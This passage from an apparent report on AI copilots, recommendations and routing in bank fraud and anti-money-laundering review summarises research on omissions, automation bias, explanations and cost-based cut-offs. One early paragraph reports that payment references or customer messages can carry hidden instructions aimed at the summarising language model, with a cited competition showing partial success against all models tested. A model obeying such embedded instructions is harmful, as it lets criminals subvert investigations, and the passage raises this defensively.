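### Missing evidence across fraud research

Other systems have similar gaps. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, July 2026) surveys 49 sources, 18 of them on fraud and investigations. None of the 18 properly reports how long each decision takes or what it costs. None reports calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Three include evidence from people or about effects on users: an evaluation of 500 automated card-fraud investigations, a comparison with reviewers in telecom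 fraud, and an experiment in which 750 people saw phishing warnings.

Comparisons with human analysts are especially scarce. One anti-money-laundering study in the survey asked a language model to judge small networks of transactions and explain its answers. The study describes the explanations as analyst-style logic but does not compare them with explanations written by human analysts. Gabani calls for a controlled study of whether AI case summaries improve reviewers' accuracy and speed, and whether they cause over-reliance.

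Another problem raised in the survey is that criminals write some of the evidence, which few evaluations test for. A payment reference or a customer's message can contain instructions aimed at the language model that will summarise it. In a public competition that Gabani cites, hidden instructions worked against all 13 leading models tested, succeeding in 0.5 to 8.5% of attempts.

The survey has one author, and its main search ended in May 2026. A spot check in July found newer papers that do report calibration or time limits. The survey includes little of banks' own fraud work, partly because publishing the details could help criminals. A vendor may have better evidence than the literature, so a buyer should ask for it.

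### How bias enters without a recommendation

Most experiments on AI summaries and drafts come from medicine. The setting differs from a bank's, but the task is similar. In both, a busy professional reads a condensed file and remains responsible for the decision.

Omitted evidence may be a bigger problem than invented evidence. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. Most comments were positive, but when physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. The true share of omissions is probably higher, since physicians could report only the ones they noticed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger study of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, which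 found a 1.47% invention rate and a 3.45% omission rate. If inventions were spread evenly at the 1.47% rate, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

An omission can also change the meaning of what remains. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a clinical summary that leaves out a pending investigation can make an open question look settled. A bank's summary could do the same if it mentioned an earlier alert on the import firm without saying that the alert is still under second-line review.

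The clearest evidence on framing comes from Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They took 100 written medical cases, had an AI "doctor" interview an AI "patient" about each one, and had a language model summarise the patient's answers. Medical students then judged the cases, and no student saw the same case in two forms. Although the summaries contained no recommendation, their readers suggested managing at home more often, and tests or referrals less often, than readers of the originals. They also agreed with each other less. Some facts may have dropped out during the AI interview, so the study can't separate the effects of wording and omission. A similar shift among bank analysts would mean more false clears.

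Sometimes the problem is a single phrase. One of the chart summaries called a patient's heart-valve disease "severe" when the record had "moderate". In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed a higher dose of diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease, but according to the full record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the relevant test had not yet happened. A phrase such as "cash deposits due to new retail sales" would also supply a reason that the records might not support. Human summaries also contain errors. Reviewers in that study found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', but a person who writes a summary has at least had to look at the records.

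Drafts add another risk, which an opinion column from Thomson Reuters calls the "First Draft Trap". According to the column, a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has already accepted its framing and from then on is only editing it.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to financial work. It gave 813 managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. About half worked in finance and checked budgets, while the rest worked in human resources and checked job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, some that an "AI employee" had, and some that a human employee had. In the AI-tool group, managers who submitted their reviews found about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of the things they flagged were not errors. Results were much the same for the supposedly human drafts,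 so the managers weren't simply trusting AI too much. No group prepared the documents from scratch, so the study can't show whether starting from a draft made errors harder to spot. Checking corporate budgets is also very different from anti-money-laundering work, and no experiment of this kind seems to have used the staff who investigate alerts or write SARs.

The "AI employee" label had no effect on average, but among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, it reduced a combined accuracy score by about 16% compared with the "tool" label. These managers also assigned less accountability to themselves and more to the AI system. A bank can avoid this risk by not giving its copilot a name and a job title.

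One summary of this experiment misleads by omission. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which briefly summarises the published article, reports that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, they found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. In the draft paper, a drop of about that size appears only among managers with AI agents on their organisation charts. Someone who read only the summary would reasonably conclude that the label affects everyone.

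### When checking costs more than drafting saves

Evidence from medicine suggests that an AI draft can feel helpful without saving much time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians edited nearly every draft and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who studied 146,000 patient–doctor conversations concluded that editing an AI-drafted reply may take longer than writing one. The investigators' ratings of Co-Investigator AI also measure how helpful it feels, so they are weak evidence of time saved.

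The time a copilot saves must also be weighed against the extra errors it lets through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes dividing the minutes saved per case by the number of extra errors per case. The result is the correction time per error at which the tool stops saving time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per case and lets through three extra errors per 100 cases, that limit is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. Correcting a wrong date in a SAR takes much less time than that, but dealing with the consequences of a missed money launderer takes far more.

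Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend checking. Suppose a reviewer who checks steadily takes κ minutes on average to find an error, if there is one. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ). Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and c the minutes lost to an error the reviewer misses. Checking is worthwhile only if q exceeds the threshold q† = κ/(c − R), and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q/q†).

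In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes. If a better model cuts that to 1%, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer responds to the better model by checking less. But making errors easier to find reduces both the errors that get through and the total cost, which is an argument for spending on source links as well as on a more accurate model.

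The model also estimates the time lost to misplaced trust. In the example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per case but lose the organisation 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, not people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

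A reviewer can keep checking a copilot's output and never find the error, because the error may be something the copilot left out. An analyst could reread the import firm's page for an hour without finding the teller's note. To find an omission, someone has to search the original records, which is the work the copilot was supposed to save.

### Four design choices and their costs

A designer can start by linking every claim to its source. The link should open the exact deposit or line of the onboarding form beside the sentence that relies on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) similarly concludes that an audit copilot's value depends partly on how easily auditors can review its work. These links are expensive to build across a bank's older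 systems, and analysts may not use them. Research cited in *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click the links that follow.

Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the study doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds. It is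 still a good reason to check that each source supports its claim before the analyst sees it.

Ordinary code can check the arithmetic. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested documents written by AI agents. Recalculating figures from the raw data caught 11 of 13 errors that a human checker had confirmed, while an AI auditor caught 2. A bank should likewise calculate the import firm's $98,400 from the transaction records and insert the result into the summary.

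The second choice is a field for missing evidence. For each type of case, the bank lists the records an analyst would expect, and the page marks each one as found, searched without result, search failed or not searched. "Branch notes: not searched" would have given the analyst a reason to call the branch. Code should fill in this field from the search logs, because AI checkers are poor at noticing absences. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Somebody has to revise the list as systems and crimes change, and analysts will stop reading the field if half its entries are always "not searched".

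Third, the analyst can record a provisional view before reading the AI's summary. They look at the transactions and original documents, choose an outcome and write a sentence explaining why. Studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance on recommendations. It is uncertain whether this works as well for summaries, and it doesn't always prevent mistakes. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and after seeing the AI's output they corrected 110 mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Recording both answers made it possible to count these changes, and a bank could do the same to see how the AI influences its analysts.

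If recording a view adds one minute per alert, an analyst handling 120 alerts a day spends two hours of a seven-hour shift on it. Recording a view makes more sense for investigations that already take hours, or for a random sample of alerts. The form also needs to make disagreement easy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to enter a correction for each one they rejected, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. An analyst who changes their mind or contradicts the draft shouldn't have to write more than one who accepts it.

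The last choice is to keep verdicts out of the summary, including "no concerns found", "consistent with retail activity", risk scores and adjectives such as "unusual". The summary can give the number, dates and amounts of the deposits, and quote the source wherever degree or certainty matters. This summary is duller and slower to read, and the order of the facts will still influence the reader. Leaving out verdicts may also hide useful warnings, like those that analysts in the money-mule project valued. The bank can show these warnings after the analyst has recorded a view.

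## Design a recommendation that a person reviews

A bank may still want the AI to propose an outcome, because a good proposal saves most of the work on an easy case. The analyst's task then becomes finding the wrong proposals and leaving the right ones alone, and they can fail at either.

### How review can add errors

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of the 50. They also overturn 19 of the 950 right ones, which is only 2%.

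| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right recommendations | 931 right decisions | 19 wrong decisions |
| 50 wrong recommendations | 20 wrong decisions | 30 right decisions |

Without review, the bank would have made 50 errors. With review, it made 39, of which the reviewers missed 20 and introduced 19. The reviewers caught 60% of the AI's mistakes, but because they also introduced new ones, review reduced total errors by only 22%.

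Since the reviewers introduce 19 errors, they must correct more than 19 of the 50 wrong recommendations (38%) for review to reduce errors. More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and h the share of right ones that they overturn. The share of wrong decisions after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h, which is lower than e only if c > h(1 − e)/e. In the example, the threshold for c is 0.02 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.38.

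The break-even point rises quickly as the AI improves. If a new model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 and reviewers still overturn 2% of its right answers, they introduce about 20 errors, more than they could remove by catching all 10. A bank that upgrades its model without changing the review may therefore end up with more errors than it would have with no review.

The sum also weights all errors equally, although they rarely cost the same. Suppose the 30 corrections were all false clears, the 19 mistaken overrides were all needless escalations, and a false clear costs ten times as much as a needless escalation. Catching two false clears would then save more than all 19 needless escalations cost. A bank should do the calculation separately for proposals to close and proposals to escalate, because the same reviewers may be worth having for one and not the other.

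### Loan experiments in which review helped

In a field experiment on loan applications, reported by Lu, Wang and Zhang in *The Power of Disagreement*, evaluators made better decisions after seeing an algorithm's recommendation than either they or the algorithm made alone. The measure counted both correct approvals and correct refusals. As Lu explains in a research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, evaluators first decided alone, then saw the recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment had four versions, which varied whether evaluators saw limited or rich information about each applicant and whether the algorithm showed the reasons for its recommendation.

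In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Lu says the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which the algorithm was wrong and the evaluators corrected it. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Evaluators were more likely to disagree, and to be right in doing so, when the algorithm's reasons looked inconsistent, which the researchers call self-contradiction. An invented example would be a recommendation to refuse an applicant when most of the factors it highlights, such as a steady income and a clean repayment record, point towards approval. Showing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective and more effective, without making them much more frequent.

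When evaluators and the algorithm simply decided in different ways, they disagreed more often but their joint decisions were no better, and too much disagreement made those decisions worse. Lu also says that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

A companion experiment with an Asian microloan company, *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), indicates the size of the effect. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), the limited data gave evaluators 12 facts common in lending, such as income and home ownership. The rich data added 60 more, including tobacco purchases, spending on online games and visits to shopping malls. With the rich data, the default rate was 10.6% when people decided alone, 5.2% when the algorithm decided, and 3.1% when people decided with both the algorithm's recommendation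 and its reasons. Evaluators did not improve on the algorithm's performance when they had the rich data without the reasons, or the reasons without the rich data.

The algorithm relied heavily on gaming activity, which is more common among men. Evaluators who saw this corrected part of the resulting gender bias. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that these evaluators connected the factors the algorithm highlighted with overlooked ones.

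These are the most encouraging results for recommendation plus review in finance, but they have limits. A lender can lower its default rate just by refusing more people, so the 3.1% is weaker evidence than the first experiment's count of right approvals and refusals. The two experiments share authors and almost the same design, so they aren't independent confirmations. A European or American bank would probably struggle to justify collecting data on its customers' tobacco purchases. A lender also learns within months whether a microloan decision was right, while a bank may never learn whether it was right to close an alert.

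### Reviewers who defer too much or too little

Other experiments have found experts leaving plain mistakes in place. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a fellow teacher had given the score and others that an AI had. Everything the teachers needed to see the mistake was on the screen. Silicon Canals describes one exercise with a score of five, although four of its five parts were ticked correct, which made it worth eight.

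Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers corrected lenient scores at similar rates whether or not they thought an AI had given them. When a score was too harsh, they were less likely to correct it if they thought it came from an AI. This widened the "grading fairness gap", the study's measure of the unfairness left after review, by 22% in relative terms. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. A bank should therefore be wary of assuming that its most technically able analysts will be its best reviewers.

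Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. In a bank, the nearest equivalent to strict marking is a proposal to refuse or escalate. If analysts behave as the teachers did, they will be too ready to accept wrongful refusals from an AI, while the AI label will make little difference to how often they accept false clears. However, evidence from school marks may not carry over to banks, and in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, labelling a draft as AI-written made little difference to how many errors managers found.

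The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, though their personal biases still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that expects reviewers to catch discrimination has to tell them so and show them what it looks like. This is hard to do one file at a time because discrimination often shows only as a pattern across many applicants.

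Some experts barely respond to AI. Equally defensible models can give the same applicant different scores. In a field experiment on 19,545 college applications, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this arbitrary variation carried over into experts' decisions and found that it hardly did. That protects applicants from flawed scores, but it also suggests that sound ones would have helped little.

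*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem among radiologists. Having patient information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but seeing the AI's prediction did not, on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction and their own information as independent evidence, when the two overlap. An analyst makes the same mistake if they are reassured that the AI agrees with them about the import firm when both relied on the same remark in the onboarding form. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless experts can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by the AI.

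Reducing automation bias is therefore an incomplete design goal. Training that focuses on the AI's failures may help reviewers catch more wrong recommendations, but it may also lead them to overturn more correct ones. In the example above, 11 more mistaken overrides would cancel the entire benefit of review.

A reviewer's own information seems to matter more than their general attitude to AI. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to record in a database, such as an impression of how the owner runs the shop. The data covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good applicants the officers turned away. LendingClub, an online lender, randomly selected some borrowers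 for human verification, and the reviewers raised interest rates. According to *Second Opinions*, these changes helped predict who would default, beyond the AI's own prediction.

Deference can also improve decisions when the reviewer's judgement is weaker than the algorithm's. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) examines a Chinese lender that first gave its loan officers a credit score as advice, then let the algorithm decide unless an officer overrode it. After the change, the gap in how much local and non-local borrowers could borrow against their cars narrowed substantially, and the gap in their default rates did not widen. Officers made only modest adjustments to the algorithm's decisions.

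For the import firm, the useful private information is the teller's note. An analyst who can phone the branch can add something to the AI's proposal, but probably not if there is only time to read the page the AI has already read.

### Why review becomes weak

When errors are rare, reviewers have little reason to look for them. An analyst who handles 120 alerts a day sees six wrong proposals if 5% are wrong, but only about one if 1% are, and will probably never hear about it if they miss that one. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less incentive to stay attentive as AI gets better, so a better algorithm can produce worse joint results. In a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs, those who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened less well.

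The displayed confidence can have a similar effect within a single queue. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is efficient if the AI's confidence is well calibrated. If the "88%" on the import firm's page should be 70%, the analyst may put too little effort into a case that needs attention.

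Time pressure makes people take shortcuts even without AI. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* used a lender's records to show that when their workloads rose, loan officers became more likely to quickly reject applicants of low socioeconomic status and quickly accept those of very high status, without careful review. A proposed answer at the top of the screen is an easier shortcut than an applicant's job title. Chen and colleagues also found that mentally tired loan officers added less to the AI's recommendations, so an analyst may give the same proposal a worse review at five in the afternoon than at nine in the morning.

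Firms also tend to blame analysts unequally for wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding a proposal. An analyst who wrongly accepts one can point to the model, the vendor and the committee, while an analyst who wrongly overrides one has nobody to share the blame with. Suppose a wrong override brings three times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance. An analyst who wants to stay out of trouble will then override only when they are more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong, although the bank would have fewer errors if the threshold were 50%. The imbalance can also run the other way. After a scandal, a bank may punish analysts for clearing any customer who turns out to be a criminal but never question a needless escalation, and its analysts will then override "close" proposals at the slightest doubt.

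How a firm measures its staff can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues found that the officers' soft information was worth more to the lender when the lender judged them on both how many loans they approved and how those loans performed. A bank that counts only closed alerts per day rewards reviewers for accepting the recommendation, because that is the fastest way to close an alert.

Finally, seeing the answer first changes what the reviewer looks for. Romeo and Conti link automation bias to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and remember evidence for what one already believes. An analyst who reads that the import firm's cash is "consistent with new retail sales" will probably look first for signs of retail and find the remark about it on the onboarding form. Without the proposal, the same analyst might have started with the wires abroad, which new retail sales don't explain.

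### Why the evidence on explanations conflicts

Explaining an AI's recommendations is often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, according to Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Vendors often offer explanations as a remedy, on the theory that reviewers who can see why the AI recommends something can tell when it is wrong. The review found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users. But technical explanations can also strengthen misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to verify the answer for themselves looked more promising. The review included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so it doesn't show how common over-reliance is compared with the radiologists' stubbornness.

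An online experiment in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests how an explanation can both help and harm. The researchers asked 200 people to classify prices with advice from an AI, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers then measured how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations reduced this directly, presumably because some people used them to spot the AI's mistakes. But explanations also made the AI seem more competent and led people to place more of the responsibility on it, and people who felt this way gave up more right answers. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people used the AI's right advice to correct their own mistakes.

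The experiment randomly assigned the explanations but not participants' trust or feelings of responsibility. The evidence that these attitudes caused the extra mistakes is therefore weaker than the evidence that explanations changed the attitudes. Participants also had little at stake in each decision, unlike an analyst whose name goes on the file.

The loan experiments are more favourable to explanations, but only when evaluators have rich information. In *The Power of Disagreement*, showing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together for these evaluators but reduced it for those with little information. This is probably because an explanation is useful only if the reviewer has something to check it against. When evaluators see only 12 facts, the algorithm's reasons mostly repeat what they have already read, which makes the recommendation more persuasive. Evaluators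 who see 72 facts can notice that the algorithm has put too much weight on gaming and ignored a fact that points the other way.

Some of the remaining conflict comes from differences in what studies measure. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more will raise accuracy in a test where the AI is nearly always right, and lower it in a test with many planted errors. Studies that measure whether users trust or like the system will tend to favour explanations, whether or not decisions improve. A buyer whose vendor reports that explanations "improved performance" needs to know how often the AI was wrong in the test and what reviewers did in those cases.

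"Explanation" can also mean different things. Most tools list the features that influenced a score, but these lists only approximate what a complex model does. A language model's written justification may be even less related to how it reached its answer. An analyst reviewing an alert would probably find a link to the exact deposits that triggered it more useful than either.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

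The most common advice is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the recommendation. The evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* did this and improved on the algorithm, but they did it in all four versions of the experiment, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from judging first. Judging first also offers limited protection, since some of the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues still gave up right answers after seeing the AI's.

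Judging first could also make people defend their first answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. If judging first raised corrections in the example from 30 to 38 but also raised mistaken overrides from 19 to 30, total errors would rise from 39 to 42.

A more basic objection is that an analyst who forms a proper view of every case before seeing the proposal has already done the work the proposal was supposed to save. The process is then close to a copilot with an automatic second opinion. Like a copilot, judging first suits long investigations or a random sample of alerts better than a whole queue.

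Requiring written reasons is cheaper, but there is little evidence that it works, and it is easy to get wrong. If only overrides need a reason, disagreeing with the AI takes more work than agreeing, and that extra work led participants in Beck and colleagues' study to accept more wrong answers. A useful form would ask the analyst, whether they accept or override, to name one record they opened and what it showed, since anyone can paste "agree with AI assessment" 120 times a day. Even this form can become less useful if the AI starts drafting the reasons too.

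An even easier step is to remind reviewers that the decision is theirs. In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu describes a microlending experiment, still under review at a journal, that presented evaluators as the primary authority in the process. They thought more deeply about each case, used the AI's advice more selectively and felt more responsible. According to the summary, this did not make their decisions worse, but there is no claim that it made them better. The reminder may still be worthwhile because changing the wording takes almost no effort.

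Many banks have a supervisor review overrides, which in the example would mean 49 second reviews. If the supervisor upholds 25 of the 30 good overrides and blocks 15 of the 19 bad ones, errors fall from 39 to 29. Even a perfect supervisor would leave 20 errors, because the supervisor never sees the recommendations that the first reviewer wrongly accepted. Reviewing only overrides also adds to the burden of disagreeing with the recommendation. Reviewing all 951 acceptances would be slow, with one error in about every 48 files.

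Choosing the second reviewer carefully might help. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, point out that a model trained on many experts' judgements reduces their varied opinions to a single answer. They propose predicting which experts would disagree with a given recommendation and asking one of them. For the import firm, that might be an investigator who used to work in a branch and distrusts tidy explanations for cash. This reviewer should see the case without the first analyst's conclusion, because otherwise they too would see an answer before forming a view. The method could increase mistaken overrides, since it selects people who are inclined to object.

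A firm can also show the recommendation only to the supervisor. Lu's summary describes an experiment in the purchasing department of a Chinese environmental technology company. When the AI advised the buyers directly, they put in less effort, relied on it too much and increased costs. When only their managers saw its recommendations, the buyers worked harder, partly because they knew someone could compare their work with the AI's. The paper is still in draft, and purchasing, unlike financial crime, has a price that everyone can see. A bank could try this by having analysts decide without the AI and letting a team leader ask about cases where the AI disagrees, though analysts might come to resent it as surveillance.

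The last remedy is to flag cases where the AI's reasons don't fit its recommendation. On the import firm's page, the AI recommends closing the alert, but three of the four factors it lists (deposits just under $10,000, quick wires abroad and a change from the expected use of the account) support escalating it. Ordinary code could detect this mismatch if the tool labels each factor as a reason to close or to escalate.

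Suppose such a flag picks out 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, including 25 of the 50 wrong ones. If reviewers overturn 2% of right answers, they will introduce one or two errors among the flagged cases, so review is worthwhile if they correct at least two of the 25 wrong ones. Among the other 900, they will introduce about 17 or 18 errors, so they must correct roughly 70% of the 25 wrong recommendations to break even. The bank should therefore move reviewers' time to the flagged cases. If it stopped reviewing the other 900, the system would be a routing design.

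*The Power of Disagreement* offers only indirect support for flags, because evaluators in that experiment noticed the inconsistencies themselves. Flags might make reviewers more alert, or they might lead them to assume that unflagged cases are safe. They also can't detect an AI that is consistently wrong. If the AI had also found a plausible retail explanation for the wires, its reasons would have been consistent, and nothing on the page would have indicated what the teller saw. Flags work best alongside a field for missing evidence, and a bank can use seeded cases to test whether reviewers still catch unflagged errors.

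### What a reviewer's involvement does to customers

The reviewer also affects people outside the bank. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with one of Germany's largest savings banks on advice about investing in personal loans. A model produced the advice, then bankers saw it and made the final decision on what the bank would recommend. They changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, average quality would also stay about the same if reviewers corrected 19 errors and introduced 19.

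The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made an initial decision, received advice and made a final decision. The researchers randomly assigned some customers to get the AI's advice and others to get the advice that the bankers had reviewed, labelled as the work of a banker and an AI. A third group got the reviewed advice labelled as the work of a banker alone.

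Customers followed the advice from a banker and an AI more closely than the advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. They followed it about as closely when the label named only the banker, which suggests that they were not responding to the combination of human and machine skills. A further online experiment found no evidence that people relied more on the advice involving a banker because they thought it was better. The banker's involvement seems to have made them more comfortable with the advice.

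The extra reliance left customers in this experiment better off because the advice was good, but it would have made bad advice more harmful. A bank that tells customers "one of our advisers has reviewed this recommendation" should know how many errors its advisers correct and how many they introduce, since customers will rely on that assurance whether or not the review improved the recommendation.

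## Design a routing system that decides which cases people see

Once a bank knows that its reviewers add little to most recommendations, it may prefer to stop sending them those cases. Routing saves reviewers more time than the copilot or recommendation designs. It also makes the choice of cases the most important decision in the process, because nobody reviews the cases the system closes.

### Scores, cut-offs and queues

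A router compares each case's score with a cut-off. In the import firm's case, the system closed an alert that scored 14 because the cut-off was 20. Cases on the other side of the cut-off wait for a person to review them. Some routers have a second, higher cut-off, above which software blocks the payment or refuses the applicant, and people see only the cases in between. Gabani recommends that firms using language models in fraud work specify what an output triggers automatically, what goes to a person and what leads to no action.

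The effect of more review depends on what happens to the cases nobody reviews. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled a security system that acts on every unreviewed alert. When analysts reviewed all the alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of real attacks the system acted on also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts wrongly dismissed one real attack in ten. If a bank closes its unreviewed alerts instead, more review would catch more criminals but produce more needless escalations.

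A router that only orders the queue is safer than one that closes cases, but when cases have a deadline, those nobody reviews in time can still close automatically. In Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system, with payments going through if no analyst reached them in time. Under one routing rule, 52% of alerts ran out of time when the same number of analysts worked at every hour. Scheduling the same total analyst hours to match when payments arrived cut that to 2%. A process owner should count alerts that run out of time as automatic closures, since nobody reviewed them.

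### Where to put the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on what a review costs and what it saves. Let p be the chance that a case is bad, s the chance that a reviewer catches it if it is, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a review. If software closes the case, the bank expects to lose p × M. If a person reviews it, the bank pays R and still expects to lose p × (1 − s) × M, because reviewers miss some bad cases. Review is therefore cheaper when

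p × s × M > R

which puts the cut-off at p = R ÷ (s × M).

Suppose a review costs $40 in total, a miss costs $20,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad cases they see. The cut-off is 40 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000) = 0.25%, or 1 case in 400. Reviewing 400 such cases costs $16,000 and catches 0.8 bad ones on average, which saves $16,000. With these costs, reviewing a case that is 99% likely to be innocent still saves, on average, four times what it costs.

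The import firm's score of 14 is a position on a scale, not a probability, so the bank has to find out how often alerts with similar scores turn out to be bad. If 0.6% of them do, a review saves 0.006 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $96 on average, and an analyst should have seen the alert.

By the same calculation, the cut-off of 20 may be too high. Reviewing all 30,000 alerts that the router closes each year would cost $1.2 million and catch 120 of the 150 false clears, saving $2.4 million. The bank would probably do even better by lowering the cut-off instead of removing it, since an alert that scores 2 is presumably much less risky than one that scores 19.

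The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do. If they wrongly escalate 3% of innocent cases and each such mistake costs $500, reviewing an innocent case costs another $15 on average, and the cut-off rises to about 0.34%.

It also treats each case separately, although all the cases compete for the same reviewers. Suppose the queue holds 20,000 alerts, of which 1,850 are bad, and the bank lowers the cut-off, adding 10,000 alerts of which 50 are bad. If the extra work lowers the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 70%, they will catch 1,330 bad cases instead of 1,480. A lower cut-off helps only if the bank provides enough reviewers.

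### When the probabilities or costs are wrong

A router with a badly calibrated model will close the wrong cases even if the cut-off is right. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 alerts a 0.1% chance of being bad. The system closes them, and the bank expects 10 false clears. If the true rate is 0.5%, there will be 50, and reviewing the alerts would have saved twice what it cost. If the model instead predicts 0.5% when the true rate is 0.1%, the queue fills with alerts that cost $40 each to review and save only $16 on average.

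Calibration matters most near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rule that acts above 80%, for which it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But calibration is hard to check around 0.25%, because 1,000 alerts at that level contain only two or three bad ones.

The cost of a miss is usually a guess, and the cut-off is inversely proportional to it. If a miss costs $2,000, the cut-off is 2.5%, and if it costs $200,000, the cut-off is 0.025%. A process owner can also calculate the cost of a miss that an existing cut-off implies. A bank that closes alerts with up to a 1% chance of being bad is acting as though a miss costs no more than $5,000. Executives may have approved that cut-off even though they would never agree in writing to value a missed money launderer at $5,000.

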